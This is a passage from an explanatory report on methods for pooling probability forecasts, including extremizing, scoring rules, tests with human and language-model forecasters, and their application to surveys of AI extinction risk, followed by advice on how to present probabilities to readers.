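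Under geometric pooling, splitting an outcome into parts can lower its pooled probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it (this follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for two forecasters, and from Hölder's for more). A questionnaire that lists several causes of catastrophe will therefore tend to produce a lower pooled probability of catastrophe, while one that lists several kinds of good future will tend to produce a higher one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example in which two forecasters assign three kinds of weather probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and 75%, 5% and 20%. The geometric pool is 75%, 15% and 10%. If the analyst merges the last two kinds before pooling, the pooled probability of the first drops from 75% to 68%. The arithmetic mean for the first kind is 67.5% either way.

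The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* opens its argument with a similar case. Exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log-odds separately for each event gives each one 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. A commenter replied that one can simply rescale the figures to a third each. The author answered that the pooled chance of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two, and that asking could only raise it. A predictable rise like this means the original estimate was too low.

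However, Neyman's best example shows that it can be useful for a rule to respond to the full list of outcomes, provided that the forecasters have ruled out different ones. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing and reports 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. The other looks under the second bed, sees nothing and reports 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed. The geometric pool gives that bed 94.6%, while the mean of probabilities gives it 49.98%. If the analyst had asked only whether the monster was under the third bed, both experts would have answered 49.98%, and no average could have recovered what they knew.

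*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula has both properties, apart from the trivial one of copying a single forecaster. It also reports that some statisticians, including Dennis Lindley, thought it misguided to judge formulas by such properties, because a pooled forecast is not one person's belief and need not behave like one. The choice of grouping matters when a survey breaks a risk down by cause or by decade, but a single yes-or-no question leaves the analyst no grouping to choose. When a survey does break a risk down, the safest course is to pool the forecasts of the total directly and publish the list of outcomes that respondents saw.

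### Which situation each average fits

People who recommend the geometric mean of odds as a default cite its external Bayesianity, its record in tests with real forecasts, and its handling of extreme forecasts. Suppose an outsider gives an event a probability of 10%, while a better-informed insider gives it 1 in 1,000. The mean of the probabilities is 5.05%. If the insider had said 1 in 10,000, the mean would be 5.005%, so a tenfold change in the insider's forecast has almost no effect. The geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

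That argument assumes that the insider had good grounds for such a low number. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, formalize this assumption as calibration, which means that events to which a forecaster gives 10% happen 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated forecaster who reports 0.1% must have strong evidence, whereas a colleague's 50% may reflect none. A pooled value of 3%, which is the mean of log-odds, is then more sensible than 25%. The same paper shows that without calibration, one forecaster who gives an absurdly low probability to something that then happens can leave the pooled forecast with a disastrous score, however well the others did.

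*Average probabilities, not log odds* assumes a different situation, in which one expert has taken everything into account, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert is which. The chance of the event is then each expert's probability multiplied by the chance that this expert is the good one, summed over all the experts. With two equally credible experts at 1% and 10%, this is ½ × 1% + ½ × 10% = 5.5%. This follows from the laws of probability without any further argument about averages.

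Another example from the same dispute is a holiday lodging that one surveyor gives a 50% chance of collapsing each night and another gives a 0.00000000001% chance. The mean of log-odds is about 1 in 3 million. But if one surveyor is right and you don't know which, the chance that the building collapses tonight is 25%. Critics replied that neither number is believable for a building that is open to guests. A building with a 50% chance of collapse each night would survive 30 nights about once in a billion times. If this one has stood for a month, the first surveyor is almost certainly wrong, and the chance for tonight falls to about 1 in 2 billion. But if an earthquake damaged it this afternoon, the earlier nights are no longer evidence against the first surveyor, and the chance is still 25%. Forecasts of an unprecedented AI catastrophe are closer to the earthquake case, because there is no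 comparable track record that could show either side to be wrong.

Two comments on the post show that you can't tell from the numbers alone which situation applies. In one, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth person says 1 in 10. The mean of probabilities is 1 in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying, while the mean of log-odds is about 1 in 20 million. In the other, the same ten forecasts are for whether you will catch a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, so the lone high answer is the one to trust. The post argues that an unreliable source can't move an average of probabilities very far. This is correct in percentage points, but for rare events one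 percentage point can be a factor of a million.

Another commenter simulated a case that favors averaging log-odds. The true chance of an event drifts over time, and each forecaster observes it once, at a random moment, and reports it accurately. The last forecaster to look has all the information the others had and more. Nobody knows which forecaster that is, but extreme values are more likely to come from later observations, so it helps to give them more weight, as averaging log-odds does. This method beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and the post's author accepted the model after some initial doubts.

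*Geometric Pooling*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, describes another situation that favors the plain average. If two people have each counted how often something happens in large, separate samples of equal size, the average of their probabilities is close to the frequency in the combined sample. For example, one event in 100 cases and ten events in another 100 make 11 in 200, or 5.5%. This situation fits test results much better than forecasts of catastrophe. Two evaluators who ran an AI model on two equally large sets of similar tasks should average the success rates.

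An analyst who bases decisions on the mixture argument (that one estimate is right, but we don't know which) should carry each estimate through the calculation and average only at the end. Suppose the annual risk of some catastrophe is either 10% or 0.1%, with equal credence. Averaging first gives 5.05% a year, which compounds to 93% over 50 years. Calculating the 50-year risk separately for each estimate gives 99.5% and 4.9%, which average 52%. The second answer is correct if the risk stays the same every year, because each year without a catastrophe makes the lower estimate more credible.

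### One answer of exactly 0%

The log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. If one respondent in a survey of a thousand answers 0%, averaging the log-odds gives 0% unless another answers 100%, in which case the mean is undefined. Pettigrew and Weisberg state the general condition that geometric pooling works only if there is at least one outcome that everybody considers possible. Averaging the probabilities avoids both problems (0% and 10% average to 5%), and the median treats a zero like any other low answer.

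Analysts usually get around this by replacing zeros with a small number, and their choice of number can greatly affect the result, for example when nine forecasters say 10% and one says 0%.

| The analyst replaces 0% with | Mean of log-odds | Mean of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.4% | 9.0% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.7% | 9.0% |

Many zeros don't mean "impossible", because a form that takes only whole percentages can't record an answer such as 0.3%. An analyst who replaces zeros should publish the replacement value along with the result.

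### Extremizing

On a single yes-or-no question, all of these rules produce a figure between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the right answer sometimes lies outside that range. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads, so an observer's odds that the coin is two-headed rise from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67%. If two observers saw the same flip, the combined answer is still 67%, but if they saw different flips of it and both came up heads, the odds are 4:1, or 80%. The analyst receives two reports of 67% in both cases, so the reports alone aren't enough to tell which answer is right.

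Extremizing means moving the pooled forecast further from its starting point to allow for evidence that forecasters don't share. On the log-odds scale,

extremized log-odds = b + d × (L − b),

where L is the mean of log-odds as before, b is the log-odds of the probability that everyone started from, and d is the extremizing factor. The formula comes from treating each forecast as the shared starting point plus that forecaster's own evidence. Averaging keeps only the average piece of evidence. If the pieces are independent of one another, given whether the event happens, they should be added up, and the sum is N times the average. So d = N is exactly right for independent evidence, and d = 1 (no extremizing) for identical evidence. In the coin example b is 0, L is 0.69 and d is 2, which gives 1.39, or 80%.

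Most real cases fall in between, including some that look independent. In Neyman's version, a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and two observers forecast whether tomorrow's flip will be heads. Each has seen one head, so both say 67%. If they saw different flips, the combined forecast should be 75%, which corresponds to a factor of 1.58, because both flips are evidence about the same unknown bias.

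The pair of forecasts from the beginning of this section shows how much depends on these assumptions.

| Assumption about the forecasts of 1% and 10% | Right combined figure |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence, both started from 50% | 0.11% |
| One forecaster is right, equal credence in each | 5.5% |
| Independent evidence, both started from 1% | 10% |

In the last row, the forecaster who says 1% has no evidence and the other one does, so the answer is 10%.

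The starting point can even determine whether extremizing raises or lowers the pooled forecast. With a factor of 1.73, extremizing the mean of log-odds (3.2%) away from 50% lowers it to 0.28%, but extremizing it away from a base rate of 1% raises it to 7.5%. An analyst can estimate a base rate for wars or elections from history, but there isn't one for extinction caused by AI. An analyst who uses software that extremizes away from 50% by default is in effect assuming that informed people would begin at even odds. Extremizing from a fixed starting point also counts shared news more than once. With a factor of 1.73, evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by 10 multiplies the pooled odds by 54. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) gives the formal reason. Logarithmic pooling is externally Bayesian only if the weights add up to 1, and extremizing makes them add up to d. The double counting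 disappears if the analyst updates the starting point on the same news.

The factor of 1.73 comes from Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* They looked for the method with the best worst-case performance when the analyst knows the starting point but not how the experts' information overlaps. They assumed, roughly, that each additional expert adds less than the one before. For two experts, plain averaging guarantees 71% of the improvement in squared error that someone with all the experts' information could achieve, and extremizing by the best fixed factor guarantees 76%. For seven experts, the guarantees are 25% and 31%. The best factor approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. The theorem covers averages of ordinary quantities, such as economic growth rates, so using the same factor on log-odds is an extrapolation. They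 also proved that no fixed factor does well both when experts share all their information and when they share none.

Analysts who can't measure how much the forecasters' information overlaps can still judge it. Satopää and colleagues expect the right amount of extremizing to increase with the number, expertise and diversity of the forecasters, and to decrease with collaboration and shared sources. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent months reading one another's arguments, which is a reason to extremize their forecasts very little.

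In other cases, no factor can fix the average. In one of Neyman's examples, two people each see a different one of two hidden coins and must forecast whether the coins match. Each can only say 50%, though together they know the answer. The remedy is to let the forecasters talk before their forecasts are averaged.

### The link with scoring rules

If forecasters will be scored on the outcome, the scoring rule can guide the choice of averaging method. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 10% forecast therefore receives a penalty of 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so the same forecast receives a penalty of 2.30 if the event happens and 0.11 if it doesn't. Under both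 rules, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, compare a pooled forecast with the policy of picking one expert at random. For every such scoring rule there is one pooled forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement over that policy, and its improvement is the same whichever way the event turns out. For the Brier score it is the mean of probabilities, and for the logarithmic score the mean of log-odds. The forecasts of 1% and 10% illustrate this (positive numbers are improvements):

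| Score and pooled forecast | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, 5.5% | +0.0020 | +0.0020 |
| Brier, 3.2% | −0.0412 | +0.0040 |
| Logarithmic, 5.5% | +0.5535 | +0.0011 |
| Logarithmic, 3.2% | +0.0248 | +0.0248 |

According to Neyman and Roughgarden, someone who uses the logarithmic score has judged that 1% and 0.1% are very different forecasts, while someone who uses the Brier score has judged that they are nearly the same. For catastrophic risks, the first judgment is usually the reasonable one, which is a point in favor of log-odds.

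The guarantee is limited because it covers the worst case and doesn't account for how likely the event is. If one of the two experts is right and each is equally credible, the chance of the event is 5.5%. Reporting 5.5% then improves even the logarithmic score by an average of 0.0315, compared with 0.0248 for reporting 3.2%. Knowing something about where the forecasts came from helps more than matching the averaging method to the score.

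## How the averaging rules perform, and what they do to AI risk figures

Analysts can rarely check how much of the forecasters' evidence overlaps, but they can check which averaging rule would have scored best on questions that have since been settled. Averaging log-odds has usually beaten averaging probabilities for human forecasters, but recent studies of language models have found a near tie or the reverse. The results seem to depend mostly on whether the forecasters were too cautious or too confident, and nobody knows which is true of forecasts of extinction risk.

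### Tests with human forecasters

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a method that averages log-odds and then extremizes the result by a single factor estimated from data. On forecasts from more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events, the method beat several widely used rules. Even without extremizing, the mean of log-odds beat both the median and the mean of probabilities. The size of the gain from extremizing is less certain, because an analyst who picks the best factor after seeing the outcomes will always find some improvement.

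*Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) corrected each person's forecasts for habitual over- or underconfidence and then averaged them in log-odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the individual problems. Only part of that gain came from using log-odds, because the correction also contributed. In an older experiment by David Seaver, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, simple averaging and log-odds averaging performed about equally well. The answers ran from 5% to 95%, a range in which the two rules give similar results.

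The most detailed comparison uses 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Someone who gave every question a 36% chance, the share that resolved "yes", would have had a Brier score of 0.230 and a logarithmic score of 0.652. Lower is better on both measures.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Logarithmic, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Logarithmic, recent forecasts weighted more |
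|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.439 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.130 | 0.410 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Same, extremized away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.393 | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Same, extremized away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.377 | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The last two rows use the extremizing factor that Neyman and Roughgarden derived, about 1.73 for a large group. The last row slightly overstates how well its rule would have performed, because nobody knew the figure of 36% in advance. Still, the order of the rules is the same in all four columns. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the Brier score of the plain mean by 0.016, twice the 0.008 gained by switching from probabilities to log-odds. An analyst with limited time should therefore remove stale forecasts before choosing an averaging rule.

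The ranking was less stable for stronger extremizing. On 847 of the site's questions, a factor of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score of the weighted log-odds mean, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened its logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A factor of 1.5 did better than no extremizing.

The forecasters also became less underconfident. By the site's measure, they were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident in the period that followed. On a later set of 330 questions, the weighted Brier scores were 0.094 for the mean, 0.091 for the median and 0.090 for the mean of log-odds, so the gap between the two means had shrunk from 0.006 to 0.004. Extremizing by whatever factor had worked best on the previous 100 questions brought almost no visible benefit over the last 200 or so. These results fit the explanation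 that averaging log-odds helps when forecasters are underconfident, because it gives more extreme results than averaging probabilities.

### Tests with language models

If that explanation is right, the plain mean should perform best when forecasters are overconfident. Douven (2026) provides such a case in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*. He gave 15 language models questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and did not let them search the internet. His main test covers 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. The mean of probabilities had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343, and the mean of log-odds was worse than both.

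A forecaster who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than any of the simple averages. The simple average that stayed closest to 50% did the least badly. Douven also trained two methods on earlier questions: a logistic regression, which scored 0.241, and a small neural network, which scored 0.264. The result is good evidence about overconfident forecasters who lack relevant information, but weak evidence about how to combine informed ones.

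Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the exact correction for one version of this problem. If two forecasters start from 50% and have independent evidence, but both exaggerate their log-odds by a factor of k, the right extremizing factor is 2 ÷ k. With no exaggeration, the factor is 2, as in the coin example. If both double their log-odds, it is 1, and the plain mean of log-odds is exactly right. If they quadruple them, it is one half, and the analyst should move the average *toward* 50%.

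In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions for language models. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. They then combined 1,121 pairs of weaker models across the groups and compared each pair's result with the best single model in its group.

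| Rule for combining two models | Matched or beat the best model | Within 5% of its Brier score, or better |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 6.2% | 30.8% |
| Mean of log-odds | 4.6% | 33.5% |
| Probabilities, trained weights | 28.1% | 65.1% |
| Log-odds, trained weights | 7.5% | 41.7% |

With equal weights, the choice of scale hardly mattered, and no scale did best in every column. Training the weights on past questions mattered far more, especially for probabilities. One possible reason is that the trained weights did not have to add up to 1. On the probability scale, the method could therefore lower every forecast, which helps if models overestimate how likely events are. On the log-odds scale, it could only move forecasts toward or away from 50%. The trained rules may also look better than they are, because the random split could put related questions in both the training and the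 test data. An example of related questions is whether it will rain in both of two cities and whether it will rain in only one.

For repeated runs of a single system, the rule matters even less. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the mean, the median and a mean without the highest and lowest values all performed about equally well over ten forecasts, and much better than one forecast picked at random. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) likewise found no consistent advantage for log-odds, but it notes that averaging log-odds limits the effect of failed runs. When a run fails, for example because of a network timeout, the system records 50%. If nine runs give 1% and one fails, averaging the probabilities gives 5.9% and averaging the log-odds gives 1.6%, though deleting the failed run would be better than either.

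### Few of the tested questions resemble catastrophes

An averaging rule that works for elections may not work for events with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The tests probably included very few events with chances below 1%, though nobody can count them exactly because the true chance of a single event can't be observed. The Metaculus comparison used forecasts in whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so none were below 1%. In Douven's test, 44 of the 94 events happened. Peng and colleagues had thousands of questions, but when they checked whether forecasts matched frequencies, they put all forecasts from 0% to 10% in one bin, where a forecast of 0.01% would be counted with one of 9%.

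Even with suitable questions, the difference would barely affect the Brier score. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. That gap is about 80 times smaller than the one between the two means on Metaculus. To show that a group of events has an average chance below 1%, with the usual 5% risk of error, a researcher needs about 300 independent questions where the event doesn't happen. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The track record is therefore a reason to prefer log-odds for ordinary questions about AI policy or company announcements, but it provides almost no evidence for questions about extinction.

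### The spread within the tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how much the choice of averaging rule can matter. The Forecasting Research Institute published the individual answers, so anyone can apply other rules to them. Of 163 answers on extinction caused by AI by 2100, seven were exactly 0%. Among the rest, the lowest was about 1 in 100 billion and the highest about 92%. One in twenty was below roughly 1 in a million, and another one in twenty was above 37%.

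The answers were spread differently in each group. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts gave answers from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, but the answers below it spanned many orders of magnitude.

The next table converts each answer to a constant risk per year from 2023 to 2100 and then combines the experts and superforecasters, leaving out the zeros.

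| Extinction risk per year | Mean of probabilities | Median | Mean of log-odds | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 0.165% | 0.0287% | 0.0136% | 12 |
| AI | 0.120% | 0.0129% | 0.0055% | 22 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.0208% | 0.0013% | 0.00094% | 22 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.0084% | 0.000064% | 0.000047% | 179 |

The choice of rule changes the combined figure for AI by a factor of 22. The gap between the experts' median and the superforecasters' median has received much more attention, but it is only a factor of 8. The rule also changes AI's share of the total risk, which is 73% by the first rule, 45% by the second and 40% by the third. Only the means of probabilities can be expected to add up across causes, for the reason given in the section on grouping outcomes, so they are the right choice for dividing a total risk into shares.

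Each mean is also sensitive to a few extreme answers, high ones for the mean of probabilities and low ones for the mean of log-odds. The highest answer contributes about a sixth of the mean of probabilities for AI but has little effect on the mean of log-odds. Removing one answer of 1 in 100 billion would raise the mean of log-odds by 14%. Neither extreme deserves so much influence. It is hard to imagine evidence that could justify 1 in 100 billion for a technology that did not yet exist.

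Then there are the seven zeros, six of which came from superforecasters.

| Treatment of the zeros | Mean of probabilities | Mean of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.120% | 0.0055% |
| Replace with 1 in a million per year | 0.115% | 0.0046% |
| Replace with the lowest other answer | 0.115% | 0.0023% |
| Keep them as 0% | 0.115% | 0% |

Putting the zeros back moves the median only three or four places down the list of answers.

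The best figure depends on what the disagreement is about. The tournament looks like the case in which one view is right and nobody knows which, since people with very different views of AI argued for months and mostly didn't change their minds. If so, 0.12% a year is the better figure to base a decision on. But the equal weights behind it are also a judgment, since the number of experts and superforecasters reflects whom the institute recruited, not how reliable each group is.

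### Mean and median among AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem in a milder form. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years at a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

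Journalists can truthfully write that the typical researcher says 1 in 20 (the median) or that researchers on average say 1 in 7 (the mean). The lower half of researchers all answered 5% or less, so the upper half must have averaged at least 23.8%. Publishing both figures therefore shows readers that a large minority is much more worried than they would guess from the median alone.

### Chains of uncertain steps

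The mean can also differ from the typical value within one person's estimate. Many analysts break an AI catastrophe into steps, such as developers building systems capable of causing it, those systems pursuing harmful goals, and people failing to stop them. They estimate the probability of each step, given the earlier ones, and multiply the results. *Dissolving AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) uses such a chain to examine what happens when the analyst is unsure about every step.

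For example, suppose a chain has six steps, and the analyst thinks the true probability of each is either 10% or 90%, with equal credence and independently of the other steps. The average for each step is 50%, so the average for the whole chain is 0.5⁶, or 1.56%. But the most likely case is three steps at 90% and three at 10%, which gives 0.9³ × 0.1³, or 0.073%.

| Steps at 90% | Credence in this case | Risk of catastrophe | Share of the mean risk |
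|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 34.4% | 0.008% or less | 0.1% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.073% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 0.66% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 5.9% | 35.4% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% | 53.1% |

The skew comes from multiplying the steps' probabilities. On a logarithmic scale the steps add, so high and low values partly cancel and the total has a roughly symmetrical, bell-shaped distribution. Converting it back to probabilities squeezes the lower half toward zero and stretches the upper half. The median and the geometric mean are both 0.073% here. Each step has a mean of 50% and a geometric mean of 30%, so each added step multiplies the ratio of the mean to the geometric mean by 1.67, and after six steps that ratio is 21.

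The objection to using the typical value as the headline is that the analyst's actual probability of catastrophe is the mean, just as it is for a group of forecasters when only one of them is right. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the mean implies that a safeguard that prevented it would save 125 million lives in expectation. The typical value, 0.073%, would put the benefit at under 6 million, because it leaves out the few cases that account for nearly all the risk.

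The mean doesn't show how an analyst's confidence is spread across possible levels of risk, which is a good reason to publish the whole distribution. In the example, the analyst is 89% confident that the risk is below 1%. Research that revealed which case is the real one could then be very valuable, since it would probably show that expensive safeguards are unnecessary and might show that they are urgent. A defender of the typical value can point to this, but it doesn't make 0.073% the right number to multiply by the stakes.

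The assumption that the steps are independent usually gets too little attention. If whatever makes one step likely makes them all likely, so that either all six are at 90% or all six are at 10%, the mean rises from 1.56% to 26.6%, while the geometric mean stays at 0.073%. The geometric mean therefore doesn't reflect the correlation between steps, which is the most important feature of the problem. In a survey, this correlation is another reason to multiply each respondent's own answers together before averaging across respondents. Drawing every step from a different respondent mixes the answers of consistent optimists and pessimists, which tends to lower the mean.

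### What to publish

Releasing the full set of anonymous answers is most useful, since readers can then apply any averaging rule they like. If privacy prevents that, a report can instead give the number of respondents and the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of answers) separately for each group. For very skewed data, the values that cut off the lowest and highest 5% are also useful.

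A report should name the averaging rule next to the headline figure and give the result of a second rule. Readers can ignore a difference of 10% or 20% between the two results, but if they differ by a factor of 22, either figure quoted alone mostly reflects the choice of rule. For a decision that multiplies the probability by a loss, the mean of probabilities is the safer headline figure. The median is better for describing what respondents typically think. The mean of log-odds is most useful for ordinary questions that similar forecasters have answered before, because a track record can then show whether it helps.

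Conventions for handling forecasts of 0% differ. Peng and colleagues set the combined forecast to 0% under all their rules if any forecast is 0% and none is 100%. Even the mean of 0% and 60% would then be 0% instead of 30%. This may be harmless in a test with thousands of questions, but not in a survey about extinction.

An adequate entry for the tournament would be: "In 2022, 163 experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100. The median was 1%; one answer in twenty was below 1 in a million, and one in twenty was above 37%. Converted to risk per year, the mean of probabilities is 0.12% and the mean of log-odds is 0.0055%. All figures leave out seven answers of 0%."

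## Stating a single probability to readers

Analysts who report a probability such as 3% need to write it in a form readers will understand. Medical researchers have tested the options most thoroughly, because doctors often tell patients the chances of diseases and side effects. In those tests, a risk usually seems about the same size whether it is written as a percentage or as a rate such as "30 in 1,000", but writing it as "1 in 33" makes it look bigger. There is almost no evidence on the specialized units some writers on risk prefer, such as nines and log-odds.

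The largest summary comes from the Making Numbers Meaningful project, which reviewed experiments on health numbers published up to 2020. It found 316 articles on probabilities that each compared at least two ways of presenting the same information to patients or other lay people. Two of the project's papers deal with single probabilities. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers whether readers could find, remember and compare the numbers and calculate with them, based on 218 findings from 99 articles. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (2025), by the same team, covers how likely and how worrying the numbers seemed, whether they changed people's intentions, and whether people trusted and liked them, based on 466 findings from 161 articles.

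The reviewers scored each finding's credibility from 1 to 10, based on factors such as sample size and whether the formats were comparable, and set aside those that scored 4 or less. They called the evidence on a question "strong" if several findings agreed and at least some of them scored 7 or more. "Moderate" and "weak" cover less consistent or less credible groups of findings, and "insufficient" covers findings that conflict or are too few. A strong grade therefore means that the answer is well supported, even if the answer is that format makes little or no difference.

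### Percentages and rates

Five comparisons showed no significant difference in how likely a risk seemed when it was stated as a percentage or as a rate with a round denominator, such as 10 in 100. A sixth did show a difference, but it also compared text with a table. Ancker and colleagues graded the evidence for "no difference" as strong. Results conflicted on which format people remember or calculate with better.

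Two other experiments did find a difference, but in opposite directions. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, 700 people rated five chances of dying from the disease (0.1% to 20%) on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk". Those who saw only the numbers gave higher ratings to rates per 1,000 than to the equivalent percentages. The gap mostly disappeared when people also saw typical risks for different ages or a description of the patient. In *From numerical to empathy*, small probabilities seemed larger as percentages than as rates per 100. These results are a reason to use one format throughout a report, but not to prefer either.

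The number of digits may matter more. One large, credible study found that people remembered percentages best as whole numbers, trusted them most with no decimal places or one, and thought the risk was higher when there were extra decimal places. If these findings hold for forecasts, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is better published as 0.4% or "about 4 in 1,000". The second decimal place means little anyway, because the forecasters disagreed so widely.

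### Why 1 in X looks bigger

In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues asked 63 patients at an Italian maternity ward to imagine that they had booked a trip to Kenya. Half read that the risk of catching malaria there was 1 in 200, and the other half read the same risk as 5 in 1,000. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the probability at 3.8 on average and the second at 3.1. Average worry was 5.2 in the first group and 4.2 in the second. The format therefore changed how likely malaria seemed, though both groups thought the disease equally severe.

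The team found the same pattern with hepatitis A, and with the risk of Down syndrome written as 1 in 12 or 10 in 120. When neither version had a numerator of 1 (3 in 48 against 10 in 160, and 2 in 5 against 40 in 100), the ratings were nearly equal. This suggests that the numerator of 1 causes the effect, not just the smaller denominator. But these two tests had only 66 and 87 participants, so they could have missed a modest difference.

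Across the literature, 16 of 22 findings show that 1 in X makes a risk seem likelier or more worrying than other formats do, although two of the 16 found this only under some conditions. Ancker and colleagues graded this evidence as strong. Two of three findings also showed that 1 in X had a greater effect on what people intended to do. The cause is unknown, though Pighin and colleagues suggested that a single affected person may be easier to identify with. It is also unclear which format gives the more accurate impression. In their last experiment, people who saw a picture of the risk rated 1 in 10 at 5.9 and 10 in 100 at 6.0 on an 11-point scale, while people who didn't see it gave ratings of 7.4 and 5.6. If the picture gives the most accurate impression, 1 in X exaggerates the risk.

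Experts may be less susceptible. When 56 doctors answered the malaria question, their answers averaged 4.5 for both versions. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.7 to +0.7, so the study doesn't quite rule out an effect as large as the 0.7 difference among the patients. Writers shouldn't assume that readers who are officials or engineers are unaffected.

The 1 in X format causes a separate problem when readers compare two risks, because the larger denominator belongs to the smaller risk. Equal changes in the denominator also produce unequal changes in risk. Going from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 removes 50 cases per 1,000, while going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 110 removes fewer than one. There is strong evidence that people calculate more accurately when denominators match, as in 25 in 1,000 and 50 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 40 and 1 in 20. The evidence that matching denominators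 help people pick the larger of two risks is weaker. Two credible studies found that people did this better with matching denominators than with 1 in X, and two found no difference.

A fixed denominator helps only if readers can see it. In an older experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, a cause of death that accounted for 12.86% of people could seem more dangerous than one that accounted for 24.14%, because the first was presented as a larger number out of a larger total. Pighin and colleagues point out that Yamagishi's participants saw the denominator only once, at the start of the session. A table headed "per 10,000" could similarly mislead readers who skip the heading.

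### Pictures and words

The picture that removed the effect in the Italian experiment was an icon array, a grid of symbols in which the colored ones stand for the people affected. There is strong evidence that adding an icon array to a rate such as 4 in 100 doesn't change how large the risk seems to people. Replacing the number with an icon array tends to make the risk seem smaller. The reviewers also graded the evidence for this as strong, but five of the 12 findings showed no difference, so "moderate" would fit their definitions better.

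An icon array has to show the unaffected people as well, because a row of four colored figures alone makes a 4% risk look larger than the number does. People remember human figures better than abstract blocks. They can also tell more easily which of two risks is larger when the colored icons are grouped instead of scattered.

Words such as "common" and "rare" are less predictable. European drug regulators define a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients. In 12 credible findings on this official vocabulary, people judged or felt a risk to be greater when they read the word than when they read the numbers it stands for. With other words, people sometimes judged or felt the risk to be greater than with numbers and sometimes smaller. Most studies of preferences found that people preferred numbers, with or without words, to words alone.

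Probability words also imply advice. "It is unlikely" sounds like a reason to relax, and "there is a chance" like a reason to prepare, even if both mean 3%. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* therefore recommends numbers for forecasts and reasoned arguments for advice. Numbers can protect forecasters' credibility too. In experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, forecasters who gave a low probability to an event that then happened lost less credibility if they had used a number.

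Stories can affect readers much more than any of these formats. In the COVID-19 study, people shown numbers that didn't fit the patient judged a 0.1% risk of death for an 85-year-old man with a heart condition and diabetes to be higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old man. They may reasonably have distrusted the numbers and relied on what they knew about the disease. But readers of AI forecasts also have opinions about AI, and a vivid scenario printed next to "3%" could affect them more than the choice between 3% and 1 in 33.

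### What natural frequencies are good for

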